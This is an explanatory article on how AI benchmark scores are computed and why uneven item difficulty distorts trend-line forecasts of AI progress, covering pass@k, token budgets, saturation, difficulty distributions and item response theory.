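# Uneven difficulty within AI benchmarks and the errors it causes in forecasts of AI progress

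## What does a benchmark score measure?

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that researchers use to compare AI models and track progress over time. Most people see only the overall result, a single percentage. AI companies publish these percentages when they release a model, and forecasters extrapolate from them to estimate when models will reach some level of ability, including abilities that could do severe harm, such as advanced hacking. But questions in the same benchmark can differ enormously in difficulty, and the percentage gives them all equal weight. A forecaster who treats every percentage point as an equal amount of progress can therefore badly misjudge how much remains.

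### Items, grading and the aggregate score

Each question, problem or task in a benchmark is called an item. An item may be a multiple-choice question that takes a person seconds, or a simulated attack on a computer network that would take an expert about 20 hours. The grading method depends on the type of answer. For multiple choice, a program compares the chosen option with the answer key. For computer code, a program runs the model's answer against a set of tests. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) graded HumanEval this way in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. HumanEval is a set of 164 hand-written programming problems with an average of 7.7 tests each. They preferred tests to comparison with a reference solution because many different programs can do the same job correctly. For free text, evaluators often use a second language model as the judge, sometimes with a rubric,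 which is a written list of criteria that allows partial credit.

Human grading is rarer because it is slow and expensive. *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes one case where it went smoothly. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the official judges graded AI solutions by the same criteria they used for the contestants' solutions.

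The choice of grading method limits what a benchmark can cover. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government evaluators, warns in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) that automation encourages test designers to choose whatever a machine can score easily. Much paid work is hard for a machine to score. Kelly Hong tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's office (report of November 17, 2026, listed under Epoch's *Our latest work*). None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's index of combined benchmark results, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

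The aggregate score is the share of items that a model gets right. If xᵢ is 1 when the model solves item i and 0 when it fails, then for n items

score = (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ) / n.

This sum does not take the difficulty of each item into account. On a 100-item benchmark, a model gains one point for a correct answer whether the question is trivial or so hard that most specialists would get it wrong.

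People read the resulting number either as accuracy on the benchmark's own items or as accuracy on the wider population of similar questions from which the items came. NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 announcement from the US standards agency, distinguishes the two. Readers usually want to know the second, which is less certain. For a model that solves 60 of 100 items, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100), or about 5 percentage points, so another 100 questions of the same kind could easily yield a score anywhere between 50% and 70%.

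### One attempt, many attempts and the conditions of the test

Language models generate text partly at random, so the same model can fail an item on one attempt and solve it on the next. Evaluators who allow several attempts often report pass@N, the share of items that the model solves at least once in N attempts. Chen and colleagues, who write it pass@k, found that their model Codex solved 28.8% of HumanEval with one attempt per item and 70.2% with a hundred.

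Three of the items illustrate how the gap can be so wide. Codex's chance of solving them on a single try was 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in a hundred is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰⁰, which is near certainty for the first two items and about 39% for the third. The average over the three rises from 36% with one try to 80% with a hundred, with no change in the model. The higher figure is useful in practice only if someone can recognise the right answer among the hundred, as HumanEval's tests make possible. A programmer without tests must pick one answer without knowing whether it is right.

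The computing budget matters as well. Evaluators usually cap the number of tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes, and stop the run when the model reaches the cap. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, raised the caps for six models on five benchmarks and found very different effects:

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Raised budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
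|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (expert-level mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many subjects) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| HealthBench (clinical reasoning) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath figure warrants some caution because it comes from only 12 problems, each worth more than 8 points, and the gain varied widely between models. The direction is still plausible, because models have ways to check their own work in mathematics and try again.

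Feedback also changed the scores. On Humanity's Last Exam, McFadyen and colleagues let models submit answers repeatedly and counted an item as solved if any submission was right. Resubmission raised scores by 9.3 points without feedback and by 25.2 points with feedback on whether each answer was correct.

When every task has the same token budget, AI agents run out first on the longest tasks. *More compute, more capability*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, found that the tokens an agent needs for a task rise roughly in proportion to the time a skilled human would take. In the institute's set of short hacking exercises, models solved around 8% of the tasks only after spending 10 million tokens or more. Under a lower cap, evaluators would have recorded those tasks as beyond the models' ability. A score that is still rising when the budget runs out is therefore a lower bound on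 what the model can do.

Tools and prompts also affect scores. A model that can run Python may use brute-force calculation to solve a problem it would otherwise have to reason through, and a model with internet access may find the answer online. A poorly worded prompt can make a capable model misread the task or refuse it. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science therefore advises evaluators to first refine their prompts on items they exclude from the reported results, and to publish their settings with the score. Scores are hard to interpret without these settings and hard to compare when the settings differ.

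### Saturation

A benchmark becomes less useful for comparing models as their scores approach its maximum. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, the journalist Timothy Lee (2026) gives the example of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing earns 25%. The best model of 2020 scored 43.9%, GPT-4 reached 86.4% in 2023, and GPT-4.1 reached 90.2% two years later. After that, companies stopped reporting the score. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model that doesn't cheat cannot score much above 93%, and the leading models were so close together that the differences between their scores could have been noise.

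A benchmark is saturated when it no longer separates the best models, usually because they all score near its ceiling. MMLU's ceiling is well below 100%, so most of the gap between the best models' scores and 100% cannot be closed.

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) measured saturation in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* by comparing the gap between the first- and fifth-place models on each of 60 benchmarks with the gap that chance alone could produce. They classed 29 of the benchmarks as highly saturated because the top models' scores were so close. The index measures only how close the scores are, so models have not necessarily mastered those 29 benchmarks. Top models can also have similar low scores, which Akhtar and colleagues call stagnation, and a stagnant benchmark can start separating models again after a technical advance. Saturation is not always a fault in the test, since the models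 may really have learned the task.

*The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that as models improve, a growing share of a benchmark's items provides no information, because every serious model solves them. The easiest items are the first to reach this point. Once the leading models score 90%, most of the remaining differences between them come from the last tenth of the items, which may be the hardest questions, faulty ones, or a mixture of the two.

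### Extrapolating a score

People commonly forecast progress on a benchmark by plotting the best score at each date, fitting a line or curve through the points and finding when it reaches the maximum score. Suppose the best model solved 20% of a hypothetical benchmark in January 2025 and 50% in January 2026. A straight line rises 30 points a year and reaches 100% in September 2027. The usual alternative is an S-curve, which starts slowly, steepens and then flattens as it nears a ceiling. The simplest S-curve is the logistic curve, in which the odds of success grow by the same factor every year. In this example the odds rose from 1:4 to 1:1, a factor of four, so the curve passes through 80% in January 2027 and 94% in January 2028. It never reaches 100%, so the forecaster has to choose a threshold, such as 95%, that counts as "solved".

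With real data, the choice of curve is often close to arbitrary. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, fitted a straight line and two kinds of S-curve to the record scores on five benchmarks, with seven to ten points for each. A straight line fitted best on two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH, although a straight line must eventually pass 100%. S-curves fitted best on the other three, though on MMLU all three shapes fitted almost equally well. The S-curves' estimated ceilings were 94% for MMLU, 92% for GPQA Diamond (a set of graduate-level science questions), and an impossible 104% for HumanEval.

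Some forecasters extrapolate a quantity with natural units instead of a percentage. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates each model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that the model completes half the time. In April 2026 Lee extrapolated METR's trend, in which the time horizon doubles every six or seven months, and predicted that models would reach week-long tasks in 2027 and month-long tasks in 2028. Hours are a better unit than percentage points, but the method has the same weakness at the upper end of its scale. The longest tasks in METR's collection took people about 30 hours, so Lee's forecast was about tasks longer than any METR had tested.

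The slope of such a trend also depends on the test conditions. AISI estimated time horizons for hacking tasks by a stricter standard, 80% success, with a cap of 2.5 million tokens per task, and found that they had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. For models of the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper with a cap of 50 million tokens, because newer models make better use of a large budget. AISI reported that two models released after the first estimate, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, were well above the fitted line. It could not tell at the time whether they were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

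### Equal scores, different models

All of these methods take the aggregate score, or something computed from success rates, and assume that the future will continue its past shape. They make no use of which items the models solved. Consider two invented models that take the same 100-item benchmark, of which 60 items are easy and 40 are hard:

| | Easy items solved (of 60) | Hard items solved (of 40) | Aggregate score |
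|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 0 | 60% |
| Model B | 40 | 20 | 60% |

Models A and B occupy the same point on a chart of scores over time, but they differ in which items they solve. Model A solves every item up to a certain difficulty and none beyond it, so it can raise its score only by solving harder items than it has so far. Model B already solves half of the hard items but fails a third of the easy ones, perhaps because of careless errors or a gap in its knowledge of one subject. Its developers could raise its score to 80% by fixing those failures, without enabling it to solve any harder problems. Model A is the better choice for routine work that requires a dependable assistant, but anyone worried about what a model might achieve at its best should look more closely at B.

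Real results differ in similar ways. NIST describes two groups of questions from the benchmark BIG-Bench Hard, on each of which a set of models averaged roughly 83%. One group consists of word problems about small tables of data, and the other of logical arguments that the model must judge valid or invalid. On the table problems, the models were fairly consistent on any given question, and results varied mainly between questions. On the logic problems, results varied less between questions, and the models were less consistent on each one. The missing 17% is therefore closer to a set of questions the models reliably fail on the table problems, and to occasional errors across many questions on the logic problems.

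The percentage of a benchmark still unsolved shows how much progress remains if equal improvements in ability let a model solve equal numbers of new items. Nothing in how benchmarks are built ensures this. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, an essay from the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that designers may have clustered their items around one level of difficulty, so a 10-point gain early on can reflect quite a different amount of progress from a 10-point gain later.

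The resulting error can go in either direction. If a model at 90% has ten items left that are far harder than the other ninety, a trend line that reaches 100% next year greatly overestimates the pace of AI progress. If a model at 2% has 98 items left that are all just above its present ability, one modest improvement will solve most of them, even though a forecaster looking at the flat early scores would have expected that to take years. Model A's 40 unsolved items might be slightly harder than the 60 it has solved, or far harder, and its score would be 60% in both cases. To tell these cases apart, a forecaster needs an estimate of how hard each item is. A statistical method called item response theory can estimate this from the pattern of right and wrong answers across many models.

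## How does an uneven spread of difficulty distort a trend line?

A benchmark score can rise quickly because models are improving quickly, or because the benchmark has many items at the level of difficulty that models have just reached. A forecaster cannot tell which is happening from the scores alone. A simple mathematical model of how a score depends on difficulty makes the problem precise and shows roughly how large the errors can be.

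### The score as a count of the items within reach

Suppose that every item has a difficulty and every model has an ability, that both lie on the same scale, and that a model solves exactly those items whose difficulty is below its ability. Write θ (theta) for the model's ability and F(θ) for the share of items with a difficulty below θ. Then

score = F(θ).

Statisticians call F the cumulative distribution function of difficulty. It climbs from 0 to 1 as θ passes the items one by one, steeply where they crowd together and slowly where they are sparse. Its slope at θ is the density of items there, f(θ), meaning the share of the benchmark's items per unit of difficulty. If ability changes over time, the chain rule of calculus gives

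speed of the score = f(θ) × speed of ability.

A model that gains half a unit of ability a year, in a range where each unit of difficulty contains 40% of a benchmark's items, gains 20 percentage points a year. A model that gains two units a year, where each unit contains 10% of the items, also gains 20 points a year. The two trend lines are identical, although the second model is improving four times as fast. The slope of a trend line therefore depends both on how fast ability grows and on how many items the test's designers chose at each level of difficulty.

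Anyone who extends a straight line through past scores assumes that the product of density and speed will stay the same. Even if ability rises steadily, the line becomes wrong when the density changes, by a factor equal to the ratio of the old density to the new one. If the items ahead are thirty times sparser than the items behind, each further point takes thirty times as long as the line implies.

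### Two invented benchmarks

In a hypothetical example, two benchmarks have 100 items each, and a model's ability starts at 0 and rises by one unit a year. The long-tailed benchmark has 90 items spread evenly between difficulties 0 and 3, and 10 between 3 and 13. The bunched benchmark has 10 items spread evenly between 0 and 5, and 90 between 5 and 6.

| Year | Ability | Score on the long-tailed benchmark | Score on the bunched benchmark |
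|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 30% | 2% |
| 3 | 3 | 90% | 6% |
| 5 | 5 | 92% | 10% |
| 6 | 6 | 93% | 100% |
| 13 | 13 | 100% | 100% |

On the long-tailed benchmark, the score rises 30 points a year and reaches 90% in year 3. A straight line through those three years predicts that the model will solve the remaining ten items in four months. Solving them actually takes ten years, because each one requires a full year of progress.

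On the bunched benchmark, the score rises two points a year and stands at 10% in year 5. At that rate, it would take another 45 years to reach 100%, but the model reaches 100% in year 6.

A logistic curve helps only a little. It flattens near the top, but how and when it does so depends on the formula, not on how difficult the remaining items are. A curve drawn through the long-tailed benchmark's scores in years 1 and 3 reaches 99% about a year and a half later, but the model actually needs nine years. A curve drawn through the bunched benchmark's scores in years 1 and 5 reaches 99% after 16 more years, but the model needs only one.

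Someone who read these charts as a record of AI progress would conclude that progress slowed thirtyfold after year 3, or sped up 45-fold after year 5, even though the model improved at the same rate throughout. Actual scores on MMLU, the general-knowledge test, have shown a similar slowdown. According to figures in Understanding AI, Lee's newsletter, they rose by only about two points a year between GPT-4 and GPT-4.1, when hardly any valid questions were left to solve.

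Real models have no sharp limit to their ability. They sometimes solve items that are usually beyond them and sometimes fail easy ones, which smooths the score curve. Suppose the model has a 50% chance of success on an item exactly at its level, 27% on an item one unit harder and 5% on an item three units harder. The score on the bunched benchmark is then 13% in year 3, 43% in year 5 and 83% in year 7. A line through the first three years would still put completion more than twenty years away. But the surge now takes several years, and there is some warning of it, because in year 3 the model already succeeds in about 8% of its attempts at the 90 hard items.

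Designers sometimes choose questions of similar difficulty on purpose. *A benchmark is a sensor* explains that giving 1,000 questions roughly the same difficulty makes a benchmark very sensitive to differences between models near that level and insensitive elsewhere. Spreading the questions out covers a wide range of ability but leaves few at each level, so the results are noisy. A test with questions of similar difficulty suits a company choosing between two similar models, but it is close to the worst choice for a forecaster following a decade of progress.

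### How uneven are real benchmarks?

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, put the relation between score and difficulty in a more general form and then measured the spread of difficulty in 25 benchmarks. They place each item at a point z on a scale from 0 to 1, with higher values for harder items. If s(z) is a model's chance of solving an item of difficulty z, the score is the average of s over all the items:

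score = (s(z₁) + s(z₂) + … + s(zₙ)) / n = ∫ s(z) dν(z).

Here ν (nu) is the benchmark's difficulty distribution, which puts a weight of 1/n at the position of each item. Writing the average as an integral separates the part that depends on the model, s, from the part that depends on the benchmark, ν. The all-or-nothing model above is the special case in which s drops from 1 to 0 at θ, which makes the integral equal to F(θ). The gap between two models' scores, such as those of this year's best model and last year's, is the average difference in their chances of success across the items.

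This leads to a problem that Sun and colleagues call measure mismatch. Two models may be equally good at easy items but far apart on hard ones. A benchmark made up mostly of easy items will then give them nearly equal scores, even if the person reading the scores cares mainly about hard problems. Sun and colleagues measure the mismatch with the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance the items would have to move along the scale to match the distribution of interest.

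Their first theorem bounds the error that a mismatch can cause. If the gap between two models changes by at most L per unit of difficulty, the gap on the benchmark differs from the gap on the distribution of interest by at most L times the mismatch. If L is 0.5, meaning at most 5 points for each tenth of the scale, a mismatch of 0.16 can distort the comparison by at most 8 points. The benchmark will then correctly rank any two models whose true gap is more than 8 points. The guarantee is weaker when success falls off more abruptly with difficulty, and the all-or-nothing model has no guarantee because the gap jumps and no finite L exists.

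The second theorem concerns which distribution of difficulty to compare a benchmark with when nobody has a particular use in mind. Suppose one model is better than another by an average of 10 points across the whole scale, but no one knows at which difficulties. A test that gives some difficulties extra weight must give others less, and if the advantage lies at those others, the test will show less than 10 points. Sun and colleagues prove that only equal weighting is certain to show the full 10, so they use an even spread as the default. But the spread is even only on the scale they chose, and stretching the upper half of that scale would make evenly spaced items uneven.

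The third theorem is about coverage gaps, stretches of the scale with no items. An improvement no wider than the largest gap may fall entirely inside it and leave the chance of success on every item unchanged, so evaluators could not detect it however many times they reran the benchmark. A wider improvement must reach at least one item, and enough repeated runs will reveal it. This is a worst case, because few real improvements would stop at the edges of a gap. But a score can still stay flat during real progress, even when the model is far below the benchmark's ceiling.

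To apply these measures, Sun and colleagues estimated the difficulty of every item with a simple form of item response theory. For 21 of the benchmarks, they ran 12 open models, ranging from 1.7 billion to 397 billion parameters, with 4 to 32 attempts at each item. For the four benchmarks of longer tasks for AI agents, they used published results from 15 to 66 stronger commercial models. They then rescaled the difficulties within each benchmark so that the easiest item was at 0 and the hardest at 1.

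Ten of the 25 benchmarks had a mismatch of at least 0.10 with an even spread, so their items would have to move by an average of a tenth of the full range or more. Eight had a gap at least that wide. Six of the benchmarks give an idea of the variety:

| Benchmark | Items | Mismatch with an even spread | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA (school science) | 4,241 | 0.178 | 0.045 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 500 | 0.164 | 0.058 |
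| HumanEval (programming) | 164 | 0.148 | 0.165 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 198 | 0.080 | 0.066 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 30 | 0.079 | 0.158 |
| CORE-Bench Hard (reproducing research results) | 45 | 0.036 | 0.113 |

ScienceQA is badly unbalanced despite having more than 4,000 items. Small benchmarks can be well balanced but still have wide gaps in difficulty. On AIME 2025, which developers commonly use to monitor models during training, the five largest gaps together cover almost half of the difficulty scale. Some gaps are unavoidable with 30 items, but in the median benchmark the largest gap was nearly four times as wide as chance would produce if the same number of items were drawn from an even spread of difficulty.

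The count of ten is approximate, because the uncertainty in a typical mismatch is about 0.011 and one benchmark just missed the threshold with 0.099. The ranking of items by difficulty was more stable, and barely changed when Sun and colleagues left out any one of the 12 models.

By the same measure, the long-tailed benchmark has a mismatch of about 0.33 and the bunched benchmark about 0.37, roughly twice the highest value among the 25 real benchmarks. Most real benchmarks therefore probably distort forecasts less than these invented ones. The two invented benchmarks have similar mismatches but produce forecasting errors in opposite directions, so a large mismatch indicates that the slope of the score will change, but not in which direction.

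A bigger limitation for forecasting is that the scale ends at the hardest question, whose position is uncertain. If none of the 12 models can solve a question, their failures don't show whether it is slightly or far too hard for the best of them. The estimate of its difficulty then depends largely on the statistical model's starting assumption about how difficulties are spread. A real benchmark could have a much longer tail of hard questions than the figures show.

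Sun and colleagues note that an uneven spread does no harm if it matches the purpose of the test. A licensing exam for doctors, for instance, has good reason to concentrate its questions near the passing standard. Where gaps do matter, designers can fill them. Sun and colleagues had a language model rewrite existing items until one had a difficulty near the middle of a gap. Adding three such items to each benchmark reduced the combined length of its three largest gaps by 21% to 39%. This makes it possible to measure progress more finely within the benchmark's range, but a forecaster looking at a model near the top of that range needs harder items than the benchmark contains.

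A benchmark's questions can also be spread unevenly across subjects. Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, examined 19 multiple-choice benchmarks and found that a single subject can dominate the average. In ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, biology outweighs geography, physics and chemistry, so a model that improves only in biology can appear to have improved at science in general.

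### Do benchmark scores have units?

In principle, a forecaster can correct for uneven density by converting each score into the ability that would produce it and extrapolating ability instead. On the long-tailed benchmark, scores of 30%, 60% and 90% convert to abilities of 1, 2 and 3, and a straight line through these reaches 13, the level of the hardest item, in the correct year. The correction works only if equal distances on the difficulty scale represent equal differences in difficulty.

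*AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, an essay published in February 2026, compares a benchmark to a funhouse mirror that stretches some parts of AI ability and squeezes others, and argues that nobody understands the distortion well enough to reverse it. On this view, scores can roughly rank models and show whether any model can yet do a particular thing. They cannot show that progress is slowing or that models are halfway to some goal, and nobody should extend a trend line through them.

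In one of the essay's examples, a model gains 20 points on a set of 300 mathematics problems, which means it has solved 60 more of them. Its mathematical ability may have improved generally, or it may have learned a single skill that all 60 problems require. Knowing exactly how hard each problem is would not show which had happened, because the 60 problems could be equally hard in either case.

The essay makes exceptions for measures with more natural units, such as the length of a task in hours, the time people save by using AI, and chess ratings. A 100-point lead in chess ratings means about a 64% chance of winning whether the players are beginners or grandmasters. Some researchers believe such a scale is possible for AI ability in general. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks by estimating how difficult each one is. Epoch AI describes the index as linear, so in theory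 a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as a rise from 140 to 150. If the index is linear, changes in the slope of its trend line are meaningful. Epoch AI reports that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) replies that the equal steps on such a scale come from an assumption. The ECI's formula places a model level with a benchmark if it scores 50%, one unit below if it scores 27% and two units above if it scores 88%. A different curve would give different distances. Lewis accepts that using another reasonable curve would leave the broad picture much the same. The more doubtful assumption is that every benchmark, from chess puzzles to science questions, follows a curve of the same shape. Without that assumption, the data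 determine which models are better but not by how much.

Hours are a real unit, but using them raises a similar problem. METR estimated a time horizon of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for its successor, Opus 4.6. Lewis points out that if ability were proportional to the time horizon, this step would be larger than all the AI progress before it. On a logarithmic scale, which counts doublings, the step is about 1.3 doublings and looks unremarkable. One reader suggested using the logarithm, which makes a tidier chart, but the unit itself doesn't establish whether ability grows with the hours or with their logarithm.

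Lewis's argument is hard to answer when a claim is about amounts, such as that one model is twice as capable as another or that the pace of progress has doubled. Forecasts of dates are less vulnerable. If we replace every value x on the long-tailed benchmark's scale with 2ˣ, the model's ability in years 1, 2 and 3 becomes 2, 4 and 8, and the hardest item moves from 13 to 8,192. Ability now doubles every year instead of rising by one unit, but it still reaches the hardest item in year 13. The change of scale alters how much the model appears to have improved, but not when it reaches each item. A forecaster can therefore predict dates without a natural unit of ability, but needs a scale on which past progress has followed a regular pattern and a good estimate of where the unsolved items lie on it.

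A regular pattern in the raw score may not continue. A commenter on *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* asks why a line that has been straight so far should not stay straight, whatever its units, and requests a counterexample. The long-tailed benchmark is a hypothetical counterexample. Its score rises in a straight line for three years and then almost stops, with no sign of the change in the first 90 points.

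Estimating how difficult the unsolved items are is the harder task. Lewis notes that if every item had a strict threshold, as in the all-or-nothing model, the results would show only the order of the items. A model that solves the ten easiest items is better than one that solves nine, but the results do not show whether the tenth item is slightly or vastly harder than the ninth. The gaps in difficulty were given in the two invented benchmarks. With real models, they have to be estimated from items that the models solve some of the time, and an item that no model has ever solved provides no such evidence.

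## How is the difficulty of a question measured?

Researchers can measure the difficulty of a benchmark item by asking experts to rate it, timing people who solve it, or recording which models solve it. Ratings and times measure difficulty for people, which often differs from difficulty for models. Models' results are more useful for forecasting, but they reveal little about how hard an item is if no model has solved it.

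### Expert ratings, human time and models' results

Experts can rate an item cheaply and before any model has tried it. Each problem in MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics, has a human-assigned level from 1 to 5, and Evan Chen's Math Olympiad Hardness Scale (MOHS) rates olympiad problems in steps of 5. Ratings put items in order, but the difference in difficulty between levels 1 and 2 may be much smaller or larger than the difference between levels 4 and 5.

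Human completion time has a real unit, but collecting it requires far more work. For METR's time horizons, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) used more than 800 timed attempts by skilled professionals, totaling 2,529 hours. The 170 tasks ranged in length from one second to 30 hours. The paper defines a task's length as the geometric mean time of successful attempts.

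The time a task takes depends heavily on who does it. When Kwa and colleagues gave outside contractors a few real problems from their own organisation's code, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. One repair took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81 minutes. The times are also least reliable for the longest tasks, where people often failed more than half of their attempts. The researchers averaged only the successful attempts, which probably makes these tasks look shorter than they are. For 21 tasks, the researchers had to estimate the time themselves.

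The simplest measure based on models' results is the share of models that fail an item. Sun and colleagues point out that this share means little unless we know which models failed. If half of a group of weak models fail one item and half of a group of strong models fail another, the second item is harder, although both have a 50% failure rate. Item response theory (IRT) corrects for this by estimating the models' ability and the items' difficulty together.

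### How well do the measures agree?

On METR's tasks, the logarithm of the time humans take accounts for about 80% of the variation between tasks in models' average success rate. The fit is this strong partly because the tasks differ so much in length. The longest takes about a hundred thousand times as long as the shortest, and almost any sensible measure would rank those two correctly. Kwa and colleagues still found that tasks of the same length varied widely in difficulty for models.

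Agreement is weaker within a single benchmark, where the items are more alike. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) used IRT to estimate the difficulty of every item in six benchmarks, based on published results from more than 4,000 models on each. It compared these estimates with measures that other researchers use as signs of difficulty for people, such as school grade, answer length and the number of reasoning steps. Most correlations were weak, and some were negative. Even experts' ratings of school science questions as easy, medium or hard matched the models' results only weakly.

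Answer length is a crude guide to how hard people find a question. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses better evidence, four sets of exam questions whose difficulty was measured by testing real students. More than 300 medical students had tried each question from the United States medical licensing exam. *RIDE* (2025) uses another human measure, the difficulty ratings for mathematics problems on the website Art of Problem Solving.

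The table gives rank correlations, which are 1 if two measures put the items in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if one order reverses the other.

| Source | Items | Measure of difficulty for people | Correlation with difficulty for models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kordi and colleagues | MATH | Answer length | 0.56 |
| Kordi and colleagues | MATH | Reasoning steps | −0.08 |
| Kordi and colleagues | GSM8K (school mathematics) | Reasoning steps | 0.49 |
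| Kordi and colleagues | MMLU-Pro (harder version of MMLU) | Answer length | −0.28 |
| *RIDE* | Mathematics problems | Art of Problem Solving ratings | 0.52 |
| Li and colleagues | SAT mathematics | Students' results | 0.39 |
| Li and colleagues | US medical licensing exam | Students' results | 0.13 |

The figure for the medical exam is so low partly because the models found the exam easy. Of the third of questions that were hardest for students, 70.4% were solved by more than 90% of the 21 models, and it is hard to rank questions by their difficulty for models when nearly every model solves them. Few questions were easy for students but hard for models. In each of the four sets, at most 1.3% of the questions that students found easiest were ones that most models got wrong. But these were all exam questions written for people, and such cases might be more common in tasks like counting, where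 models have made surprising mistakes.

Human ratings may also be least informative about the hardest items. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) compares the five human-assigned difficulty levels of MATH-500 with difficulties estimated from models' answers. Typical difficulty for models rises with each level, with a few exceptions in geometry and algebra. The spread within each level also grows, so forecasters can estimate an item's difficulty for models less precisely from a top-level rating than from a bottom-level one.

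Language models do not judge difficulty reliably enough to solve the problem. Li and colleagues gave 21 models each question with its answer and asked how hard students would find it. The models' estimates had an average correlation of 0.28 with students' results. GPT-5, at 0.34, did worse than the older GPT-4.1, at 0.44.

The main experiment by Kordi and colleagues suggests that difficulties estimated from models' results capture something about how models learn. They sorted the items of each benchmark into ten groups from easiest to hardest, trained seven small models on one group at a time and tested them on the other nine. Training helped most on groups of similar difficulty. It helped less as the gap in difficulty grew, and sometimes the trained model did worse than before. This happened whether the training items were easier or harder than the test items, so learning to solve hard items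 does not necessarily make a model better at easy ones.

### The Rasch model

IRT comes from educational testing, where exam designers needed to compare students who had taken different questions. For benchmarks, researchers treat each language model as a student. In the simplest version, which Georg Rasch published in 1960, each model has an ability θ and each item has a difficulty b. The chance of success depends only on the difference between them:

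P = σ(θ − b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b)).

The function σ (sigma) is the logistic curve, the same S-curve that forecasters fit to scores over time, but with ability instead of the date on the horizontal axis. A model solves an item 88% of the time if its ability is two units above the item's difficulty, 50% of the time if the two are equal, and 12% of the time if its ability is two units below. Each additional unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by e, or about 2.7, so the chance of success never reaches 0% or 100%.

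Researchers estimate the abilities and difficulties from a table with a row for each model, a column for each item, and a success or failure in each cell. They look for the values that make this table most probable. The probability of the table for a given set of values is called the likelihood, and they calculate it by multiplying together P for every success and 1 − P for every failure.

Suppose that three models with known abilities of −2, 0 and 2 each try one item, and two of them solve it. The likelihood is highest at the difficulty for which the expected number of successes equals the actual number:

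σ(−2 − b) + σ(0 − b) + σ(2 − b) = 2.

At b = 0 the three chances are 12%, 50% and 88%, which add up to 1.5 expected successes. That is fewer than the two observed, so the item must be easier. At b = −1.1 the chances are 29%, 75% and 96%, which add up to 2, so −1.1 is the estimate. If only one model had solved the item, the estimate would have been +1.1.

When the abilities are also unknown, researchers can start with rough guesses for them, estimate the difficulties, use those difficulties to improve the ability estimates, and repeat until the numbers stop changing. Many researchers also add a prior, which is an assumption, made before seeing the results, about how abilities and difficulties are distributed. The prior has little influence on the estimated difficulty of an item with many successes and failures, but a large influence when an item has only successes or only failures.

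If every AI model tries every item equally often, the Rasch model puts the items in the same order as their failure rates do and changes only the distances between them. It ranks items better than failure rates do when different AI models have tried different items. The distances matter more to a forecaster than the order, because they indicate how much further ability has to rise.

### Discrimination and information

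The Rasch model assumes that success rises equally sharply with ability on every item. The two-parameter model drops this assumption by giving each item a discrimination a:

P = σ(a(θ − b)).

| Ability minus difficulty | a = 0.5 | a = 1 (Rasch) | a = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 27% | 12% | 2% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| +2 | 73% | 88% | 98% |

As *a* grows, the curve approaches the all-or-nothing model from the previous section. For multiple-choice questions, researchers can add a floor to the curve, so that a model guessing among four options succeeds 25% of the time.

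In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks and found that discrimination varied about tenfold within each one. Statistical tests rejected the assumption of equal discrimination on all eight. The benchmarks measure whether models refuse harmful requests, answer harmless ones and tell the truth, and a model succeeds on an item if it behaves as the benchmark's makers wanted.

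When items differ in discrimination, which of them is harder can depend on who takes the test. For example, item A has difficulty 2 and discrimination 0.5, while item B has difficulty 1 and discrimination 2. A weak model of ability −1 solves A 18% of the time and B only 2% of the time, so B is harder for it despite having the lower difficulty parameter. A strong model of ability 3 finds the order reversed, solving A 62% of the time and B 98% of the time.

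Estimates of discrimination are also fragile. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models in half and used one half to find the 25 most discriminating items in AdvBench, a benchmark of harmful requests. On the other half of the models, those items had on average only 28% of their original discrimination. A suitable prior raised this to 68%. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* found that items keep little of their discrimination when translated.

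That 2026 paper found that, on a set of school mathematics problems, the questions' discrimination in one language had an average correlation of about 0.10 with their discrimination in another. Discrimination therefore depends partly on a question's wording. Low discrimination can also indicate a faulty question. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, found that many of the questions with low discrimination had the wrong answer marked as correct.

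Discrimination and difficulty together determine how much a single attempt reveals about a model's ability. Statisticians measure this with the Fisher information, which for the two-parameter model is

I = a² × P × (1 − P).

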